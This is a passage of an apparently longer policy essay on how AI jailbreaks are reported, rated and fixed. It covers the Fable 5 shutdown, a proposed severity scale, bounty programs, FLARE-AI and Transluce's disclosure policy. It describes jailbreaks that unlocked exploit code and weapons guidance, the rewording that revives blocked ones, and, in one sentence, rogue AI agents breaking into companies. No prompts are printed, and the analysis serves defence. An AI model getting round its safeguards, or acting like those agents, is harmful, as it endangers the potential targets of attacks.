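To get Fable back online, Anthropic worked with the government on a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, users get a notice and an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic deliberately made Fable's original classifiers strict, so that they blocked some probably harmless requests in order to catch more of the dangerous ones similar to them. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, and says the Amazon technique only unlocked requests within it. If that is right, the new classifier made Fable more annoying for programmers but hardly any safer.

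One of Amazon's results, in which Fable wrote exploit code for the researchers, doesn't fit this description very well. Any of the other models could have written the code too, but Anthropic says it wants Fable to refuse this kind of help. In a later post, Anthropic divided hacking requests into four groups, from "benign" to "prohibited", and put exploit development in the second most dangerous group. Fable is supposed to block requests in that group until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

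The 99 percent figure applies to the technique in the report. Anthropic gave no figure for reworded versions, and rewording had revived many of the jailbreaks that OpenAI blocked in 2023. Moussouris had also publicly described Amazon's method by June 15, and Fortune had reported it. Publicizing the method was fairly safe while Fable was offline, but anyone could try it once the model returned. Anthropic therefore needed to block the method by then, even if it had been harmless in June.

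Anthropic also set up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It promised to start work on temporary protections as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers were using against power grids or banks. Anthropic made these changes within three weeks of one report, while Microsoft made a comparable change in 2000 after years of complaints.

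Outsiders can now submit hacking jailbreaks for Fable 5 through HackerOne. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the program pays nothing but does not require a non-disclosure agreement. Finders may publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. These terms resemble the deal Microsoft offered the L0pht in the 1990s. Anthropic and OpenAI also have programs that pay for jailbreaks involving biological and other weapons.

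Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, argues that outside pressure produced the new program. The timing supports this, since Anthropic announced the program in the same post as Fable's return. But Gleave also says that when FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, reports a jailbreak, the developers listen, dispute how serious it is, set their own timetable and don't guarantee to act. A public address for reports does not change how developers respond to them.

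The company made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them.
- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test the repairs.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help write a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

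Part of this continued nearly two years of cooperation. The second commitment gives officials a better chance of hearing about the next serious jailbreak from Anthropic rather than from a competitor.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had argued about a jailbreak without an agreed way to rate its severity. Software companies have for years rated flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic explicitly modeled its proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale on CVSS. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Microsoft, Google, other Glasswing partners and Amazon, whose report had started the dispute. The early version Anthropic published in July scores a jailbreak on four axes.

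| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they have | Other tools or models can do the same | Expert-level results, or a great saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it works for | A single vulnerability | Many targets and techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many attempts | Success on the first or second try |
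| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public, or just as easy to find |

The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been.

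Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the technique.

Anthropic's main example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a logging tool used by a vast number of programs. It became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a serious rating because the attacker would have gained something nobody else had. A jailbreak that produces the same finding today is rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

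A rating can therefore go out of date. A jailbreak that lets a leading model find flaws no other model can may be of very little use to attackers a year later, when cheaper models can find the same flaws. Developers and officials would need to repeat the comparison with other models regularly, and both would have to trust whoever ran it.

By Anthropic's account of its tests, Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers nothing they lacked, so it would probably be rated CJS-0. That is awkward, because Anthropic wrote the scale and the jailbreak had just led to the shutdown of its main product. But it is sensible to treat help that people can already get elsewhere as less severe, whoever benefits. CNAS, which had no product to defend, did the same in the four axes it proposed before Anthropic published any of this.

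The fourth axis may unintentionally give finders an incentive to publish jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores higher if its finder posts it online than if the finder keeps it confidential, and Anthropic proposes to use the scores to decide how urgently it responds. Publication could therefore bring a faster repair for any jailbreak with some capability gain. Duncan Harris's remark about emergency patches gave Oracle's critics the same incentive in 2006. A public jailbreak is more dangerous, so a developer is right to deal with it sooner, but the developer could reduce the incentive to publish by promising to repair confidentially reported jailbreaks by a fixed date.

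Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. The forum is a nonprofit supported by the AI industry. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of those six were already working on Anthropic's draft, so the forum's version may well be based on it.

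Anthropic has said it will use its scale to decide its own responses. The forum's system was still a proposal in November, and governments can choose whether to pay attention to either.

### Pressure from the state

The link between Amazon's report and Anthropic's fix is unusually clear. While the government was keeping its model offline, Anthropic trained the new classifier to block the behavior described in the report. Microsoft, by contrast, may have been planning its fix for pwdump anyway. No one has reported a comparable effect from Pliny's public claim.

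This makes the case good evidence that an AI developer can change its safeguards quickly when it stands to lose a product, but not that publishing jailbreaks works, because Amazon published nothing. In terms of the Carnegie Mellon model of a vendor's costs, the government raised Anthropic's share of the loss without first telling attackers anything. In theory, that speeds up the patch and does less harm than full disclosure. But in the model a vendor's loss is proportional to the damage its customers suffer, whereas Anthropic went more than two weeks without its best models over a jailbreak that may have endangered nobody.

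The shutdown also hurt people defending software. Glasswing's partners, who used Mythos 5 to find and fix vulnerabilities, lost access to it for at least two weeks, although the report was about Fable.

The episode gives anyone who can reach senior officials a reason to take a jailbreak to them first, since Amazon got a result in about a day. An independent researcher who called the White House would probably get nowhere, much as strangers who wrote to Microsoft in the 1990s waited longer than David LeBlanc did. Companies with that access may also compete with the developer they report. There is no evidence that Amazon wanted to damage Anthropic, but another company could use the same route to get a rival's product withdrawn, especially if officials act before anyone has tested how serious the jailbreak is.

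Developers have learned to do what officials ask and argue afterwards. "Companies will not screw with the White House", one person familiar with the matter told Axios, calling the result "a de-facto licensing regime". Such compliance may be useful when a jailbreak is dangerous, but when it is minor, the safest course for the company is to block more than it needs to, so users have more requests refused. Moussouris objected that defenders won't be able to keep up with attackers unless all AI models can help them as Fable did.

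The pressure also fell on only one developer. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. In July FAR.AI tested the cost of getting four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or hacking attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. FAR.AI published the results after Anthropic added its new classifier, so they don't show how strong Fable's safeguards were in June.

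The developers whose safeguards cost about as much as a cheap phone to break had faced no such order. Officials could defend their choice by arguing that weak safeguards matter less on a model that can do less damage, but another company might still conclude that advertising how dangerous its model would be without safeguards is risky.

The government has since begun to set up a more regular process. Federal agencies had until August 1 to establish classified tests of what the leading models can do, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Stanciuc reported on August 4 in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) that the White House had settled on a voluntary framework, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into several companies. Testing before release could show officials how serious a jailbreak is before they have to decide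 how to respond. In June, officials had known for some time that Fable was coming, but they learned of the jailbreak from Amazon two days after the model's public release.

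## Where jailbreaks can be reported in 2026

Amazon could take its Fable 5 jailbreak straight to senior officials. Almost everyone else who finds a jailbreak has to use whatever channel the developer offers, and in 2026 most large developers' bug bounty programs don't accept jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for the most dangerous ones, but finders must sign a confidentiality agreement that sets no date after which they may publish. Several groups are trying to build a reporting system closer to the one software companies have.

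### What each developer accepts

OpenAI opened a public bug bounty for safety problems in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It pays for prompt injections that can take over someone else's agent at least half the time, but jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It prefers flaws that it can fix the way it would fix a software bug.

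OpenAI has a separate, private program for reporting jailbreaks that might help someone make a biological weapon. In July OpenAI (2026) made this program permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a confidentiality agreement if accepted. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* works in largely the same way. It pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of biological questions, and gives participants free access to a protected model to practice on.

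Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty covers its code and infrastructure but excludes jailbreaks. The May 2026 version of the bounty's rules lists an email address for reporting them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, lists a different one.

Gleave wrote the August 2026 essay on jailbreak disclosure with Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS Research. The two found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok) all exclude jailbreaks from any reporting programs they run. The table gives the rules from March to August 2026. A dash means that the program doesn't accept jailbreak reports, so its terms for other flaws don't clearly apply to jailbreaks.

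| Program | Accepts jailbreaks? | Confidentiality agreement? | May the finder publish? | May the finder tell other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Yes | No | Yes, after agreeing on the timing | Yes |
| Anthropic, Model Safety | Universal ones, on biological threats | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Not clearly |
| Anthropic, ordinary bug bounty | No, but takes them by email | — | — | — |
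| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal ones, on biological threats | Yes | No, the agreement covers all findings | Not clearly |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | No, with occasional exceptions | — | — | — |
| Google | No, refers users to feedback buttons and forms | — | — | — |
| Meta | No | — | — | — |
| SpaceXAI | No, refers finders to an email address | — | — | — |

A finder whose jailbreak is out of scope loses the reward and may also lose legal protection. Bug bounty rules usually include a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Trying to get dangerous answers out of a model breaks the developers' usage policies, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the promise may not protect someone whose finding the program excludes. The NTIA survey showed that legal threats worry even software researchers, who mostly look for flaws that vendors agree to hear about.

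Even for software flaws, the AI developers' terms bind them less strictly than the deadlines researchers won from software vendors. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them to tell no one else about a flaw until it gives written permission, and its own rules set no deadline for giving it. OpenAI had a similar rule in its security program in 2024, but aimed to give permission within 90 days. Project Zero also gives vendors 90 days, but then publishes whether or not they agree.

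### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

Google doesn't think a disclosure program is the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". The objection is reasonable, since a bug bounty works best when one report leads to one repair. Small changes of wording can revive a blocked jailbreak, so a company that paid for each new version could spend a lot without getting closer to a lasting fix.

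Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic did roughly that for Amazon's technique with a new classifier for Fable 5, which it had ready in under three weeks.

Google's argument also doesn't explain why its alternatives are so poor. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could mark an answer as "Offensive/Unsafe", but nobody acknowledged the report. They could also explain on a legal form why the answer was unlawful in their country, but the form came with a warning that Google might do nothing. Neither option had a place to describe the jailbreak, which is what an engineer would most need. Google could accept descriptions of jailbreaks without paying for them or promising a repair by any date.

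Google rewards reports of some attacks on its models. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of reporting systems that also proposes a shared one, Google divides prompt attacks into four categories and accepts reports of three. It sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere.

### Confidentiality and weapons

Secrecy is easier to defend for a weapons jailbreak than for most software flaws. A published exploit for a web server puts the server's owners at risk until they install the patch, but an attacker who spends a day using a published jailbreak to collect instructions for biological weapons will still have them after the developer blocks it. The terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want to loosen the current agreements, think it is unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak before the developer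 has fixed it.

The agreement for Anthropic's Model Safety program also covers jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. This is harder to justify, but an old jailbreak can be a good starting point for a new one. It also protects the test questions and classifier details, both of which could help an attacker.

These are good reasons to keep the text of a jailbreak secret, but much weaker reasons to hide that somebody found one. Participants may reveal only that the program exists and that they belong to it, so they can't say how often testers succeed or how long Anthropic takes to respond. The restriction is also one-sided, because Anthropic may publish anything participants submit, for purposes such as safety research.

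The agreements may also prevent a finder from warning other companies. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so a finder will often have more than one developer to tell. Anthropic asks people who find ordinary software flaws to report them to each affected company separately. Developers can share jailbreaks under an agreement arranged by the Frontier Model Forum, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to disclose how much they use it. SpaceXAI was not a member of the forum in June.

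Katie Moussouris asked why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organization "what's wrong with them", possibly for no pay. Many people who won't sign post their jailbreaks on X instead, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. If so, terms meant to prevent publication are leading to some of it. Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder could also be tempted to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

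Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement in which finders would keep the full prompts and the harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could tell governments and other affected developers at any time. This would keep nearly all the protection against misuse, and I can't see what the public would lose.

They also want developers to publish the standards they use to grade jailbreaks and to let an independent expert hear appeals. At present Anthropic decides "based on our sole criteria and discretion" whether a jailbreak reveals enough to earn a reward. A company that has advertised the strength of its safeguards has a reason to grade harshly that an independent expert wouldn't have. The published standards would need to leave out details that might guide an attacker.

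### Reports that get no answer

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak for xAI's model and emailed it to the company's safety address. The email included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automatic reply. Under RFPolicy, which didn't count automatic replies, Barton-Cooper could have published after five working days. But publishing this jailbreak could have helped someone build the weapon, so the usual remedy for an unresponsive vendor wasn't available.

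Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may lead developers to ignore reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that companies might avoid documenting the risks of their models, because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Suppose someone uses a jailbreak to hurt people, and the victims sue. If the developer studied a report of that jailbreak, judged it serious and delayed the repair, the victims could use its files as evidence that it knew about the danger.

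AI developers care about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, and withdrew its support after a public backlash. But that doesn't show that anyone at xAI ignored Barton-Cooper's email for legal reasons, since a small or disorganized safety team would explain the silence just as well. Ignoring the email would also be a risky legal strategy, because Barton-Cooper has a copy, and a jury might think worse of a company that never opened a warning than of one that was slow to act on it.

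A developer may also respond to a report without permanently fixing the problem. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) describes the complaint of a researcher who worked with people from Carnegie Mellon's CERT group and found seven ways to jailbreak large models. Two of the jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's Claude, and the company marked both as "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market launch in November, the researcher retried one of them, called Inception, and it reportedly still worked with exactly the same prompts. The researcher says that Anthropic didn't answer messages about this.

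In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center issued a notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), which covered a jailbreak called Inception and another that affected several companies' services. A jailbreak of that name had already been public for about a year and a half. If it is the same one, neither a private report nor a public notice produced a lasting fix.

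So far this is only the researcher's account. How serious the jailbreak is depends on what Claude still provides, because the answers from models in the study ranged from recipes for Molotov cocktails to advice on enriching uranium. Anthropic has concentrated its strongest safeguards on weapons capable of mass harm, and it might reasonably leave a jailbreak that unlocks only milder material for later, but it shouldn't then call the jailbreak resolved.

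### FLARE-AI and CERT/CC

FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is meant to replace this collection of forms and email addresses with a single form. Its developers come from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents and consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations.

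The 12 systems had little in common. OpenAI's form on the platform Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while the one for MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI had 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Only one gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to keep or send even as evidence. Many AI researchers hadn't heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and even more hadn't heard of CERT/CC. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion is one reason so many jailbreaks end up on social media. If they're right, some people publish because they don't know whom to tell, rather than to pressure anyone.

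Suppose someone finds a jailbreak that works on three companies' models. A FLARE-AI report would go through these steps:

1. The finder first classifies the problem, and the form then shows only the questions that apply to it. Six fields are compulsory.
2. The form asks for details that developers need in order to reproduce the problem, such as the model's version and whether the finder used it through a website or another company's product.
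3. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a standard report that the recipients' computers can read.
4. The finder either downloads the report and sends it personally, or has FLARE-AI send it to several developers, coordinators and public databases at once.

CERT/CC is one possible recipient of jailbreak reports, and two of the paper's authors work in Carnegie Mellon's CERT group. CERT/CC can contact all the affected companies, as it does for software flaws. If it also applied its usual 45-day limit, jailbreaks would have a disclosure deadline that no developer controlled. CERT/CC withholds exploit code when it publishes a software flaw, and would presumably withhold jailbreak prompts too.

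During development, testers used the form to report real flaws they had already found. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described the project as early-stage and wrote that it depends on developers choosing to take part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop it, and one of its authors works at Google, but Google's own program still does not accept jailbreaks. Better forms would not have got Barton-Cooper an answer from xAI, though xAI might have found a call from CERT/CC harder to ignore than an email from a stranger.

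Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent clearinghouse that checks who the finders are, grades the jailbreaks, and notifies the affected developers and governments at the same time. After an embargo, it would help finders publish and pay them from a fund supported by the developers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the developer took to fix them.

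Those figures could answer some of the questions that remain open about software, because a clearinghouse would record when each developer first heard of a jailbreak. Public records of software flaws don't include the equivalent date. But the clearinghouse would also hold many working jailbreaks, including some that get models to help with weapons, and would tempt intruders as the Zardoz archives did.

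### A government process

A plan CNAS published in June 2026 would have the US government assess jailbreaks. CAISI and the NSA would meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The two agencies would also have a permanent process for reproducing each new jailbreak, trying variants of it and testing it on other companies' models. Anthropic ran the test on other companies' models itself after the Fable 5 shutdown, but it would have been much more useful beforehand.

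The agencies would then judge the jailbreak's severity by how many subjects it worked on, whether it kept working in long conversations and agents' tasks, how dangerous the answers were, and how many people could reproduce it. A fix for that one technique might be enough for a minor jailbreak. For worse ones, officials could ask for broader changes to the safeguards, limit the model to users who had proved their identity, or shut off public access. They could also help likely victims protect themselves, for example by strengthening computer systems that attackers might use the model to target.

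This would be much better than a 90-minute deadline by telephone. But CNAS also wants the process to authorize public disclosure, and if finders had to wait for that permission, they could no longer publish when nobody acted. Some may hesitate to send a working attack to the NSA, which breaks into foreign computers as part of its job. Officials who received a report could also recommend taking the model offline, which the finder might not want.

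In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator reportedly withheld a universal jailbreak for fear of more model bans. People who practice full disclosure expect embarrassment to push the developer to fix the flaw, but after the Fable 5 shutdown they also had to consider that publishing a jailbreak might lead to everyone losing the model. Fear of a ban can therefore keep a dangerous jailbreak away from attackers, but the developer doesn't learn what to fix unless the finder reports it privately.

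### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026, the nonprofit Transluce, which tests AI systems, divides the problems it finds into security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws. A problem counts as a security vulnerability only if nearly everybody agrees it is bad, it could soon help malicious people do real harm, and it has a specific fix that the developer could feasibly make. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, along with other severe weaknesses in safeguards against hacking or biological weapons.

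Transluce generally tells the developer about such a vulnerability first and publishes within 60 days, unless both agree to wait longer because the developer is making an honest effort to fix it. It may also warn other developers whose models could have the same weakness.

The requirement that a fix exist is hard to apply to universal jailbreaks, because a developer can usually block the reported version but not every variant. Google might say that no specific fix exists. To guard against superficial fixes, Transluce may withhold some of its attack prompts from the developer, then use them to test whether the fix stops more than the examples in the report. David Litchfield could have used this method to catch several of Oracle's bad patches before customers installed them.

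Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing behavioral flaws, such as flattery, manipulation and bad responses to people in a mental health crisis. It considers, among other things, whether public knowledge would help people choose a safer product without being of much use to attackers. Publishing a jailbreak does little to protect its potential victims, but someone who reads that a chatbot encourages delusions can stop using it or keep a child away from it. The old argument that disclosure lets users defend themselves therefore applies well to behavioral flaws, and customers can put pressure on the developer by leaving.

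The policy also has exceptions. Transluce may withhold details that would help people make weapons, especially when the flaw is in a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded. It may give no advance notice to a developer that has retaliated against researchers or offers them no legal protection. This gives developers a reason to treat researchers decently, but Transluce is one small organization, and a company may not care much about losing its early warnings.

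### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began giving some outside evaluators much closer access. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from the nonprofit METR now had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. They also publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

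If their agreed work covers it, people with this kind of access could find out whether a company really fixed a jailbreak it had marked as resolved. They could then report that a safeguard was weak without publishing a way around it, which removes the main objection to full disclosure. A public report from METR would also be harder to dismiss as "theoretical" than a stranger's post on X.

But the companies choose these evaluators and can presumably decline to renew their access. Transluce accepts that privileged access may require a binding confidentiality agreement, which may prevent it from following its usual disclosure policy. Its 60-day limit could therefore be least secure at the companies that give it the most access. Independent finders such as Barton-Cooper have no such access to lose, but they still have few places to send a weapons jailbreak unless they sign an agreement of their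 own.
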